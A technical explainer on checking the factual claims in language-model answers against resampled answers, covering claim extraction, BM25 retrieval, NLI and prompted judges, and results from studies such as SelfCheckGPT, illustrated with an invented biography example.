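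Short samples cause a similar problem. Suppose the main response about Ada Morrow runs to 400 words and two of the five samples stop at 80, before covering her later career. No claim about that career can then score above 0.6, even if the model would make it consistently in longer samples. A limit on output length can also cut samples short. The simplest remedy is to ask for a set length in the original prompt. If the main response has already been generated, the sampling prompt can include an extra instruction to match its length, but then the samples no longer answer exactly the same prompt.

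*IUQ* writes up to three questions about each claim and puts them to the model in a fresh session, so it can check claims that other samples don't mention. Direct questions also help when a long answer builds on an early mistake. In one example, the model got a historical figure's profession wrong and invented biographical details to match. Its other samples gave much the same account, but when asked only about the profession, the model gave inconsistent answers.

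A set of 235 biographies by GPT-4o led to 4,759 claims, 10,433 questions and 31,299 answers. Some claims are also hard to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". She is also a comedian and writer, so correct answers to "What was her profession?" can differ, but asking "Was she an actor?" reveals the answer.

### From sentences to claims

An ordinary program can split an answer into sentences with very little computation, while extracting claims takes a language model. There are also more claims to check, about five per sentence in Bouchard and colleagues' data. A typical answer had around 25 claims, so comparing each one with ten samples took about 250 comparisons. But claim-level scores detect errors better than sentence-level scores, and claims are easier to grade. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade material that Gemini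 2.5 Flash had already graded, the two models' grades matched on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences.

The model that extracts the claims can make mistakes. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model missed three others. This error rate is low, but the sample was small and the answers covered well-documented subjects.

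It is less clear how finely to split. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". A workable rule is to split wherever one part could be true and another false, and to stop when further splitting would only produce trivial statements. By that rule, a claim *IUQ* quotes from one of its models, "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan", should be split again to separate the year from the place.

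To stand alone, a claim needs its dates and conditions as well as names, so "She left the company that year" might become "Ada Morrow left Harland Chemicals in 1958". Adding more than the claim needs can make it fail self-evaluation, because a sample has to support every detail. "Ada Morrow, a British chemist, left Harland Chemicals in 1958" would fail against a sample that includes her departure in 1958 but not her nationality.

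### Claimify and ambiguous sentences

Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft Research built an extraction method called Claimify. For each sentence of an answer, it gives a language model the user's question and some of the neighbouring text. The model first removes anything unverifiable, such as opinions and advice, then looks for ambiguity, and finally splits what remains into claims. It puts any context it adds from elsewhere in square brackets, so readers can see which words it inferred.

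Claimify's unusual step is its check for ambiguity. It looks for words with an unclear referent, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. One of its examples is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context shows that A makes solar panels and B reduces farms' water use, the model rewrites the sentence with the second meaning. It resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the interpretation. Otherwise, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if parts of it are clear. This happened to 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the language model.

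The evaluation compared Claimify with earlier methods, three of which also extract claims, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. With GPT-4o, 99.0% of Claimify's claims followed from the source text, compared with 89.1% to 99.2% for those three. Claimify was clearly better at separating the verifiable parts of a sentence from the rest. It captured 88% of the verifiable pieces of information and left out 89% of the unverifiable ones. DnD captured 92% but left out only 20%, and VeriScore left out 97% but captured only 56%.

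Metropolitansky and Larson tested whether a claim had lost important context by writing a version with as much context as possible, searching the web for evidence on both versions, and checking whether the verdict changed. Claimify did well on about 81% of its claims, slightly more than the 78% to 79% for the other methods. Removing the ambiguity step didn't significantly change this result, but it made Claimify worse at separating verifiable from unverifiable content.

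GPT-4o did both the extraction and most of the grading, and people checked samples of the results. Claimify also handles missing dates poorly. It may accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California" because no word in it is ambiguous, but nobody can check that claim without knowing the period.

### How a bad split spreads

Suppose a model claims that "Ada Morrow was born in Leeds in 1931", when she was really born in York that year. Two of the five samples support the whole claim, so it scores 0.4. If the claim is split, the year scores 0.6 and the place scores 0.4. Without the split, a filter that deletes claims below 0.5 would remove the correct year along with the wrong city. Anyone labelling claims for recalibration would also mark the whole statement false, so the recalibration function would be fitted without the information that the year was correct.

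A claim that no longer names its subject does more damage. Suppose the main response contains the sentence "Morrow studied under Edith Vane, and she won the society's medal in 1962", and the splitter returns "She won the society's medal in 1962". The search for relevant sentences has no name to match, so it may return a sentence from each sample about Vane winning the medal, and the judge may accept it as support. If "she" referred to Morrow, a false claim then gets a high score. Replacing "she" with "Morrow" as a guess is no safer, because if "she" referred to Vane, a true statement would get a low score. Claimify would drop the sentence if the context didn't make clear who "she" was, but the statement would then stay in the answer unchecked.

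Dropping a few words from a claim can also change its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that describes Stephen Miller, a policy adviser to President Trump, as "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". A splitter might shorten this to "Miller has been described as an architect", and evidence about a building architect called John Miller would then support the claim.

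Opinions are a problem because samples often share them. Biographies tend to praise their subjects, so all five samples might call Morrow one of the finest chemists of her generation. The claim would score 1.0 even though no fact could settle it, and anyone labeling it true or false for recalibration would have to guess. The high score would also make the whole answer look more reliable. If ten factual claims average 0.5, adding two opinions that each score 1.0 raises the average to 0.58.

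## Finding the sentences that bear on a claim: BM25 and its alternatives

Most of a long sample is irrelevant to any one claim. A biography of Ada Morrow covers her education, career and awards, and perhaps one sentence mentions where she was born. The *retrieval* step picks out that sentence, or the few most likely candidates, for the judge to read. Retrieval can make results worse when the samples are short.

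### What retrieval saves

The most thorough method would split every sample into claims too and compare each claim in the main response with all of them. With 25 claims in the main response and 10 samples of 25 claims each, this takes 25 × 10 × 25 = 6,250 comparisons per answer. Bouchard and colleagues considered this design but rejected it because it required too much computation. Comparing each claim with each whole sample took them about 2.5 hours for each combination of model and question set on one Nvidia T4 graphics processor. Comparing claims with claims takes 25 times as many comparisons, so at the same speed it would have taken more than 60 hours. Splitting the samples into claims would also have added ten language-model calls per answer.

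Retrieving one short passage from each sample brings the number of comparisons down to 25 × 10 = 250, the same number as judging each claim against every whole sample. Compared with that simpler method, retrieval only shortens what the judge reads. If a sample has 250 words and the retrieved sentences have 60, the judge reads 15,000 words per answer instead of 62,500. This matters most when the judge is a large language model, since companies usually charge by the length of the input.

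Zhang and colleagues suspected that the small NLI models often used as judges are less accurate on long texts. They also noticed that older methods, which compare whole answers, give misleadingly high similarity scores when the answers are long. For example, two biographies of the same person look alike overall even if they disagree on every date.

### The BM25 formula

BM25 (the letters stand for "best matching") came out of research on search engines in the 1980s and 1990s. Here the query is a claim $c$ and the texts to rank are the sentences $s$ of one sample:

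$$\text{score}(s,c) = \sum_{t \in c} w(t)\,\frac{f(t,s)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,s)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\dfrac{|s|}{\bar{\ell}}\right)}$$

$$w(t) = \ln\left(1+\frac{n-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ of the claim, and $f(t,s)$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in the sentence. A word that the sentence lacks adds nothing. The weight $w(t)$ depends on how rare the word is, where $n$ is the number of sentences in the collection and $n_t$ is the number that contain $t$. The sentence is $|s|$ words long, and the average sentence length is $\bar{\ell}$.

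The other two symbols are settings. $k_1$, usually between 1.2 and 2, controls how much repeating a word raises the score. The fraction never exceeds $k_1+1$, however often the word occurs, so repeating one word can add only a limited amount. $b$ controls the correction for length, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and 0.75 is a common choice. Without the correction, long sentences would have an advantage simply because they contain more words.

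BM25 needs no training or neural network, and it ranks a dozen sentences in almost no time. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) uses it with AlignScore, a model that rates how well one text supports another.

### Ranking three sentences by hand

The claim is "Ada Morrow was born in Leeds in 1931". Suppose that sample 3, which gives York as her birthplace, has three sentences:

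- "Ada Morrow was born in York in 1931."
- "Morrow studied chemistry at the University of Leeds and later taught there."
- "She joined Harland Chemicals in 1952."

Search programs usually ignore very common words such as "was", "in" and "she". That leaves five words in the claim (Ada, Morrow, born, Leeds, 1931) and five, seven and four words in the sentences, so the average sentence length is 5.33 words.

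"Ada", "born", "Leeds" and "1931" each occur in one of the three sentences, so each has a weight of $\ln(1+2.5/1.5) = 0.981$. "Morrow" occurs in two and has a weight of $\ln(1+1.5/2.5) = 0.470$. No word occurs twice in the same sentence, so the fraction in the formula is the same for every matching word in a sentence and depends only on the sentence's length. With $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$, the scores are as follows.

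| Sentence | Words shared with the claim | Sum of weights | Length factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in York | Ada, Morrow, born, 1931 | 3.412 | 1.029 | 3.51 |
| Studied at Leeds | Morrow, Leeds | 1.451 | 0.877 | 1.27 |
| Joined Harland | none | 0 | 1.127 | 0 |

The York sentence ranks first by a wide margin even though it contradicts the claim. This is the right result because retrieval should find the sentence on the same topic as the claim, and the judge should then decide whether the two agree. A search for agreement would rank the sentence containing "Leeds" first, and the contradiction would never reach the judge.

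### One search per sample

The search has to run separately within each sample because the consistency score measures how many samples support a claim. Pooling the sentences from all the samples and retrieving the best few would lose that information.

If we pooled all five Ada Morrow samples and retrieved the two highest-scoring sentences, they would probably come from samples 1 and 2, because "born in Leeds in 1931" shares one more word with the claim than "born in York in 1931" does. The judge would receive two supporting sentences and no contradicting ones. Searching each sample separately gives two supporting samples out of five, or a score of 0.4 if the other three count as non-support.

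Pooling sentences from all the samples therefore favours agreement. Within one sample, the sentence about Morrow's birth is mostly ranked against sentences on other topics, but in a pool the supporting sentences are ranked against the contradicting ones and tend to come out higher. A single sample that mentions Leeds three times could supply all the evidence. The estimates of sampling error in the consistency score also assume that each sample counts once, which pooling does not guarantee.

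The word weights $w(t)$ can come from all the samples together, as long as the search still returns sentences from each sample separately.

### The self-endorsement study

*Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of BM25 in this role. It is older work, done mainly with the 7- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. Because the aim was to produce better answers, its four-step method does more than score claims.

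1. The model answers the same prompt $N$ times at temperature 1. The main experiments used $N = 10$.
2. The model splits every answer into claims, so each answer takes a turn as the main response.
3. The model checks each claim against each of the other answers. The prompt tells the model to take the other answer as truth and asks whether the claim is "true, false, or inconclusive".
4. The program either selects the answer whose claims have the highest average score or has the model write a new answer from the best-supported claims.

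The score of claim $j$ in answer $i$, called its *endorsement score*, is

$$g(f_j^i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq i} e(f_j^i, Y_k)$$

where $f_j^i$ is the claim, $Y_k$ is another answer, and $e$ is the model's judgement of whether $Y_k$ endorses the claim. If "true" counts as 1 and the other two verdicts as 0, this is a consistency score based on $N-1$ samples.

With ten answers of about 17 claims each, step 3 takes around 10 × 17 × 9 = 1,530 judgements per biography. To reduce the compute needed for each judgement, Wang and colleagues used BM25 to pick the $K$ claims in $Y_k$ most similar to the claim under test and showed the model only those. BM25 ranked extracted claims instead of the raw sentences of each sample. This avoids some trouble with pronouns, because the model was instructed to make every claim self-contained.

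For the rewritten answers, the program kept only claims with high endorsement scores. The 7B model's claims needed the support of all nine other answers, and the 70B model's needed a score of at least 0.8. The program then grouped similar claims to remove repetition, and the model wrote a new biography from the remaining claims.

The main test used biographies of 183 people. A small language model with access to Wikipedia graded the claims in the final biographies. The table gives the percentage of correct claims.

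| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 53.2 | 63.1 |
| Model revises its answer | 52.6 | 64.9 |
| Model picks the best of its answers | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Model asks itself checking questions | 54.8 | 64.0 |
| Selection by endorsement, whole answers | 58.2 | 66.5 |
| Selection by endorsement, $K = 3$ | 59.6 | 67.7 |
| Rewriting, whole answers | 67.7 | 73.1 |
| Rewriting, $K = 3$ | 65.7 | 73.0 |

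Rewriting raised accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points and shortened the biographies only slightly, from 16.8 to 14.9 claims for the 7B model and from 20.0 to 18.3 for the 70B model when the judge saw whole answers. The checking questions raised the 7B model's accuracy much less and cut its biographies to 9.8 claims.

Two answers were enough to help. With $N = 2$, the 70B model's rewritten biographies were 70.4% correct, rising to 71.3% when the claims came from two answers but were checked against all ten. Endorsement scores rose with accuracy for both models, more clearly for the 70B one. The 7B model endorsed some false claims too readily, which may be why it had more unanimously supported claims available for rewriting, an average of 16.7 compared with 11.3 for the 70B model.

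The method also worked on shorter answers. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with explanations allowed, rewriting raised the share of correct claims from 57.4% to 65.0% for the 7B model and from 65.1% to 71.7% for the 70B model. Mixtral solved almost the same share of GSM8K problems with self-endorsement (80.8%) as with plain majority voting (80.3%).

### How many sentences to keep

Wang and colleagues varied $K$ while rewriting the biographies. The last row shows the version without retrieval, in which the judge sees the whole answer.

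| Claims kept from each answer | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | 72.4 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 73.0 |
| 5 | 66.8 | 73.2 |
| All | 67.7 | 73.1 |

With one retrieved claim, the 7B model got almost two thirds of the improvement it got from whole answers, and with five it got over 90%. For the 70B model, the number of claims kept, $K$, hardly mattered. Keeping five claims cut computation by about half. Each rewritten set contained roughly 2,700 claims for the 7B model, so the percentages have a standard error of at least 0.9 points. The 7B model's loss at $K = 1$ is probably real, but the difference between keeping five claims and keeping all of them could be due to chance.

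Wang and colleagues found that the larger model was less sensitive to their settings in general. The different thresholds may also have contributed, because a stricter threshold needs more reliable retrieval. Suppose all nine other answers support a claim, but BM25 misses the supporting text 5% of the time. The claim then passes all nine checks with probability $0.95^9 = 0.63$, so the 7B model's threshold, which requires all nine, would discard more than a third of such claims. The 70B model's threshold allows one miss, so 93% would survive.

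The table on selection and rewriting fits this explanation. For both models, on both biographies and TriviaQA, retrieval improved selection and worsened rewriting. Selection averages over all the claims in an answer, so a few missed sentences matter little, but in rewriting a missed sentence can cause a claim to be removed. The differences are small, though, between 0.1 and 2 points.

This tests retrieval only indirectly, because it measures the accuracy of new biographies, which also depends on how well the model writes them. It doesn't measure how often BM25 found the right text. And because the judge was a language model that can read a whole biography without difficulty, the results don't show whether retrieval helps a small NLI model.

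### The closest sentence or the whole sample

Two studies tested NLI models and got different results. Zhang and colleagues first compared each sentence of an answer with each whole sample. Their variant, LUQ-Pair, compares the sentence with every sentence in the sample and uses the highest entailment score. Across six models, this strengthened the correlation between uncertainty and factual accuracy by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, while splitting the answer into claims strengthened it by 2.1 to 6.0 points.

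Bouchard and colleagues tested the same idea and added two methods that need less computation to find the closest sentence. The first compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The second method, BERTScore, embeds the words of both texts and matches each word with its closest counterpart. The table gives the AUROC for sentences of the main response, averaged over five models. The second question set asks for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

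| Score for each sample | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by the whole sample | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Highest entailment by one sentence | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Highest BERTScore with one sentence | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Highest cosine similarity with one sentence | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Using the whole sample was clearly better on biographies and matched the best alternative on the other set. One likely reason is that a sentence in the main response contains about five claims, and a single sentence in a sample rarely covers all five, while the whole sample can support them from several places. This should be less of a problem when checking single claims, but Bouchard and colleagues didn't test closest-claim matching because it would have required 6,250 comparisons.

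Text length may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Bouchard and colleagues' biographies averaged 80 to 96 words and their science and geography answers 132 to 156, while Zhang and colleagues' answers averaged 206 to 307. Using the whole sample worked better on the shortest texts and worse on the longest. With the same entailment formula that Zhang and colleagues used, the whole sample still worked better on both of Bouchard and colleagues' question sets, but its advantage was 0.08 on the shorter answers and 0.03 on the longer ones. Length is only a plausible explanation, because the studies also used different NLI models and measures of success.

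A 90-word biography has about five sentences, so keeping only three of them saves little and risks losing the one that bears on the claim. For samples of that length, the judge should read everything. Retrieval makes more sense when samples are several hundred words long or the judge is expensive to run.

The two similarity-based rows give little evidence of how well embeddings work for retrieval, because they used similarity as the final score, without a judge. "Born in Leeds in 1931" and "born in York in 1931" have similar embeddings, which helps in finding the York sentence but makes similarity a misleading measure of support.

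### Matching words or meanings

Search researchers call matching words with a formula like BM25 *sparse* retrieval, and matching embeddings *dense* retrieval. Dense retrieval can connect "born" with "birthplace", which BM25 cannot. It still takes little compute because the network processes each text only once. For 25 claims and 10 samples of five sentences each, the network produces 75 embeddings, which are then compared with simple arithmetic. Comparing every claim with every sentence using an NLI model would mean running the model on 1,250 pairs.

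*Hybrid* retrieval combines the two rankings. A common way to do so is to give each text the score

$$\sum_{L} \frac{1}{60 + r_L}$$

where $r_L$ is its rank in list $L$, starting here from zero. A text near the top of both lists does best. A *reranker* can then reorder the leading candidates. This is a neural network that reads the query and a candidate together, which is more accurate than comparing separate embeddings but also slower.

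*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) compares these options for ordinary fact-checking, in which a program searches an external corpus for evidence. The 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 judged the evidence, reading at most eight passages per claim. A reranker chose the passages in all the results below.

In one experiment, the program checked claims against all 5.4 million pages of a Wikipedia snapshot, split into 20.8 million two-sentence passages. Wikipedia contained enough evidence to settle 128 of the claims. BM25, which only matches words, found the complete evidence for 86 of these, compared with 111 for dense retrieval and 109 for hybrid retrieval.

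Samples are much closer in size to the stores of 46 and 52 passages that the program searched in the other experiment. There, dense and hybrid retrieval got exactly the same claims right. The verdicts with BM25 were 1.0 and 4.3 percentage points less accurate, which could be due to chance. A sample of 10 or 15 sentences is smaller still, so even a crude ranking has a good chance of including the right sentence in its top three or five.

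Finding more evidence didn't reliably improve the verdicts. In the full Wikipedia search, 66.0% of verdicts were correct with BM25 on one set of claims and 55.9% on a harder set, compared with 62.0% and 57.0% with hybrid retrieval. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the hybrid version again, it scored 66.0% and 51.6%, so differences of this size don't show which method is better. Some of BM25's verdicts may also have rested on good evidence that the annotators hadn't marked.

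For self-evaluation, BM25 is a reasonable starting point, and embeddings are worth adding if the samples vary a lot in wording. A reranker makes little sense because it has to read every pair of claim and sentence, and an NLI model could judge each pair directly for about the same compute.

### Where the search goes wrong

Paraphrase is BM25's most obvious weakness. If sample 3 contained "Her birthplace was York" instead of "Ada Morrow was born in York in 1931", the sentence would share no words with the claim and score zero. The sentence about studying at Leeds would rank first. With $K = 1$, the judge would receive only that sentence, and the sample would seem not to address the claim even though it clearly contradicts it. Reducing words to their stems, so that "studied" matches "study", doesn't make "born" match "birthplace".

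Pronouns cause a milder version of the same problem. If the York sentence began with "She", it would share only "born" and "1931" with the claim, while the sentence about studying would share "Morrow" and "Leeds". Each of these four words would then occur in only one sentence, so they would all have the same weight. The York sentence would still rank first, by 2.34 to 1.60, but only because it is shorter. The judge would also have to guess who "she" is. Splitting the samples into self-contained claims solves this but takes extra model calls. Giving the judge the preceding sentence as well is a remedy that takes less compute.

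In the opposite case, the subject's name occurs in nearly every sentence, so it doesn't help identify the relevant ones. The formula above rightly gives such a word a weight close to zero (0.13 if it occurs in all of three sentences). But some versions of BM25 leave out the "1 +" inside the logarithm, which lowers the weight to −1.95, so naming the subject reduces a sentence's score.

Taking the word statistics from a large general collection creates a different problem. If "Morrow" occurs in 20 of a million sentences and "born" in 50,000, the name has a weight of 10.8 and "born" only 3.0, so almost any sentence containing the name would outrank "She was born in York in 1931". If every sentence in the samples is about the same person, the simplest fix is to leave the name out of the query.

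Word statistics from a single sample are too coarse to be very useful. In the example above, "later" and "1931" have the same weight because each occurs in one sentence, although the year is a much better clue. Counting words across all ten samples gives more stable weights, and the subject's name still counts as common.

Evidence can also be split between sentences. A sample might contain "Her parents ran a bakery in Leeds. Morrow was born there in 1931." These sentences entail that Morrow was born in Leeds only when read together. A search that returns only one sentence will miss this, and so will LUQ-Pair, because it judges one sentence at a time. It is better to retrieve several sentences, put them back in their original order and judge them together.

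Pavlíček and colleagues give an example that is harder for any search. To check that the founder of Acme was born in France, a program needs three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim. Even finding all three passages may not be enough. In two of their real cases, two passages together supported a claim, and the judge reached the correct verdict. But it marked each passage as partial support, and a rule that required one fully supporting passage overturned the verdict.

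Retrieval can also drop a correction. For example, a sample might contain the sentences "Several obituaries have Ada Morrow born in Leeds in 1931. They are mistaken." The second sentence shares no words with the claim, and a judge given only the first may count the sample as support. Keeping the neighbouring sentences, or the whole sample if it is short, helps prevent this.

A search for the top three sentences returns three even when nothing in the sample is relevant. This does no harm as long as the judging model can answer that the text doesn't settle the claim. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the claim was that the Russian Blue, a breed of cat, is popular and known for its intelligence. The three retrieved statements were mostly about the cat's coat, and the model correctly answered "inconclusive". In another example, the claim was that the coat ranges from light to dark grey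 and may have a sheen. The retrieved statements mentioned neither the range nor the sheen, but the model answered "true", perhaps because it would have done so without them.

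## Judging whether a sample supports a claim

The judge receives a claim from the main response and either a whole sample or the sentences retrieved from it. It returns a label such as "supported", or a number between 0 and 1.

The judge should compare the claim only with the sample's text, without considering whether either is true. Sample 3 gives York as Ada Morrow's birthplace, so it contradicts the claim "Ada Morrow was born in Leeds in 1931", even if every reference book gives Leeds. Samples 4 and 5 are harder to judge because they don't mention where she was born. Long answers to the same prompt cover different details, so many samples don't address a given claim, and the score depends heavily on how the judge treats those samples.

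### Three scores from one NLI model

An NLI model outputs probabilities of entailment ($p_e$), contradiction ($p_c$) and neutrality ($p_n$), which add up to 1. Bouchard and colleagues define three ways to turn these into a support score.

| Score | Formula | Value when the sample is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment probability | $p_e$ | Near 0 |
| Non-contradiction | $1 - p_c$ | Near 1 |
| Contrasted ratio | $\dfrac{p_e}{p_e + p_c}$ | Could be anything |

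The three formulas differ only in how they treat the neutral probability $p_n$, so they give the same number when $p_n$ is zero. Entailment uses $p_e$ alone. Non-contradiction adds all of $p_n$ to $p_e$, because $1 - p_c = p_e + p_n$. The contrasted ratio drops $p_n$ and rescales $p_e$ and $p_c$ to add up to 1.

This rescaling can make noise look like evidence. Suppose a passage is unrelated to the claim, and the NLI model gives $p_e = 0.02$, $p_c = 0.01$ and $p_n = 0.97$, which means it assigns 97% probability to the passage not settling the claim. The contrasted ratio is still $0.02/0.03 = 0.67$, which looks like moderate support. Swapping $p_e$ and $p_c$ would give 0.33, which looks like moderate disagreement.

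### Verdicts on the five Ada Morrow samples

The table gives the right verdict on each sample, with invented but typical probabilities from an NLI model.

| Sample | Verdict | $p_e$ | $p_c$ | $1 - p_c$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Born in Leeds in 1931 | Supported | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2. Born in Leeds in 1931 | Supported | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3. Born in York in 1931 | Contradicted | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
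| 4. Grew up in Leeds | Not mentioned | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 5. Nothing about her birth | Not mentioned | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Average | | 0.41 | | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The same five samples give the claim a score of 0.41, 0.79 or 0.66, depending on the formula. A filter that deletes claims scoring below 0.5 would remove it only under the first formula. Samples 4 and 5 account for nearly all of the difference.

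With labels instead of probabilities, the score is 2/5 = 0.4 if samples that don't address the claim count against it, and 2/3 = 0.67 if the program drops them. The judge might also wrongly accept "grew up in Leeds" as support, which would raise the first score to 0.6.

### Asking a language model to judge

A prompted language model can judge support in place of an NLI model. Manakul and colleagues used a short prompt that gives the sample as "context", then the sentence, and asks "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" The model answers yes or no. A sample that doesn't address the claim should get a "no", so it counts against the claim, as it does with the entailment probability.

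*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) uses a similar yes/no prompt and a three-way prompt with the answers "supported", "refuted" and "not mentioned". Both include the instruction to answer "purely based on the given sample and not your own knowledge". The three-way prompt separates samples that contradict the claim from samples that don't mention it, so the program can later give them different weights.

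Some samples don't fit neatly into any of the three answers. Prompts for related tasks show two ways to handle them. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), the judge checks sentences from medical answers against quotations from clinical guidelines. If a quotation contradicts even one point in a sentence, the verdict is "contradicted", even if the quotation supports other points. By that rule, sample 3 contradicts the Morrow claim even though it has the right year. When the judge can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives the claim less credit.

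In *Beyond Questions* (2026), the judge must answer "cannot be determined" when the evidence both supports and contradicts a statement. This rule makes sense for passages from different sources, since one of them may be wrong. It would also suit a sample that gives Leeds in one paragraph and York in another, because such a sample neither clearly supports nor clearly contradicts the claim. But a judge that applied the rule to sample 3 might call it neutral because the year matches, and so miss a real disagreement about the place. Splitting the claim into year and place avoids this problem.

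### Trained alignment scorers

A third kind of judge is a small model trained for this comparison, such as AlignScore, which Liu and Wu used after BM25 retrieval. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore builds on the language model RoBERTa and was trained on data from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, fact verification and paraphrase. It splits the source text into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each sentence being checked against every chunk, and keeps the highest probability that the two are "aligned". If there are several sentences, it averages their scores.

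A claim is usually one sentence, and a 250-word biography fits into one chunk, so AlignScore usually produces one probability for each pair of claim and sample. A sample that doesn't address the claim is not aligned with it and should score near 0.

Liu and Wu chose AlignScore over prompting a language model because it runs much faster. Their figures imply about 25 to 36 judgements a second on one Nvidia A100 processor. AlignScore's outputs were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the average over four samples fell near 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Each output was effectively a yes/no verdict, and only more samples would have made the scores finer.

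### Should silence count against a claim?

Counting a sample's silence against a claim penalises true but minor facts that most biographies leave out. But a model that invents a detail in one answer often doesn't invent anything on the same subject in the next. The other samples then don't contradict the detail, and their silence is the only sign that it may be false.

*Atomic Calibration* directly compares a yes/no score with a three-way score. The yes/no score is the share of all samples that support the claim, and the three-way score is the share that support it among only those samples that support or refute it. Three models answered three sets of questions: biographies, LongFact (questions on 38 topics) and WildHallu (things that real users asked chatbots about). Llama 3 8B then judged each claim against 20 samples. The table shows the results for the answers that Llama 3 8B also wrote.

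| Question set | AUROC, silence counts against | AUROC, silence dropped | Calibration error, silence counts against | Calibration error, silence dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.831 | 0.642 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| LongFact | 0.773 | 0.585 | 0.085 | 0.126 |
| WildHallu | 0.820 | 0.654 | 0.111 | 0.219 |

Counting samples that don't mention a claim as evidence against it was better on both measures for all three models and all three question sets. This is probably because ignoring those samples can give an invented detail a high score. If one sample out of 20 repeats the detail and the other 19 don't mention it, the claim scores 0.05 when the 19 are counted and a perfect 1.0 when they are ignored. If no sample mentions the detail, the formula that ignores such samples divides zero by zero and needs a special rule.

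The two scores also came from different prompts, so some of the gap may reflect how well an 8-billion-parameter model handles three answers instead of two. But the gap is 16 to 19 points in AUROC, which is probably too large for this to explain fully.

However, counting omissions against a claim can make its score misleading. Scores based on agreement were lowest on average in the middle of an answer. *Atomic Calibration* suggests that this is because answers tend to open and close with general statements that recur in most samples, such as that the person made an important contribution to their field. The middle contains specific events, which differ between samples. A low score there may mean only that the detail is optional. Asking the model directly about the claim, as *IUQ* does, is one way to find out.

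### SelfCheckGPT, the founding experiment

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) showed that comparing an answer with samples could find false statements. It tested GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), which is long obsolete, so its numbers are now mainly historical, but later work still uses its design and two of its judges.

The researchers chose 238 people and other subjects from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia article openings, picking from the longest articles to avoid very obscure subjects. GPT-3 wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about each. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences, finding major inaccuracies in 39.9% and minor ones in 33.1%, and rating the other 27.0% accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and when they disagreed, the researchers used the harsher label.

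Manakul and colleagues compared every sentence with 20 samples in five ways:

- **BERTScore** finds the most similar sentence in each sample and averages the similarities.
- **Question answering** turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions, answers them once from the main response and once from each sample, and counts how often the answers differ.
- **N-gram** counts how often words or short sequences of words occur across the samples and the main response. The best version looks only at the rarest single word in the sentence.
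- **NLI** uses a classifier called DeBERTa and the probability of contradiction, leaving out the neutral class.
- **Prompt** puts the yes/no question above to ChatGPT.

The main measure was *AUC-PR*, the area under the precision–recall curve. If a program flags every sentence whose score passes some threshold, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the program flags. A looser threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and AUC-PR summarises precision over all levels of recall. Flagging at random gives a precision equal to the share of false sentences, whatever the threshold. Of the 1,908 sentences, 1,392 were false, so the baseline is 72.96 out of 100 for finding false sentences and 27.04 for finding accurate ones.

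The last column below gives the correlation between a method's average score for a passage and the average human label. "Major errors" is a harder test of detecting sentences with major inaccuracies, and it excludes the 32 passages that were entirely invented.

| Method | False sentences | Major errors | Accurate sentences | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | – |
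| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 | 57.0 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 | 61.1 |
| Rarest word | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 64.7 |
| NLI | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 74.1 |
| Prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 78.3 |

The headline score of 93.42 partly reflects a high baseline. The prompt method closed 76% of the gap between random guessing and a perfect score on false sentences, 55% on accurate sentences and only 33% on major errors. Errors were easiest to find when nearly everything was wrong. Newer models make far fewer errors, so the test on major errors is a better guide to current use.

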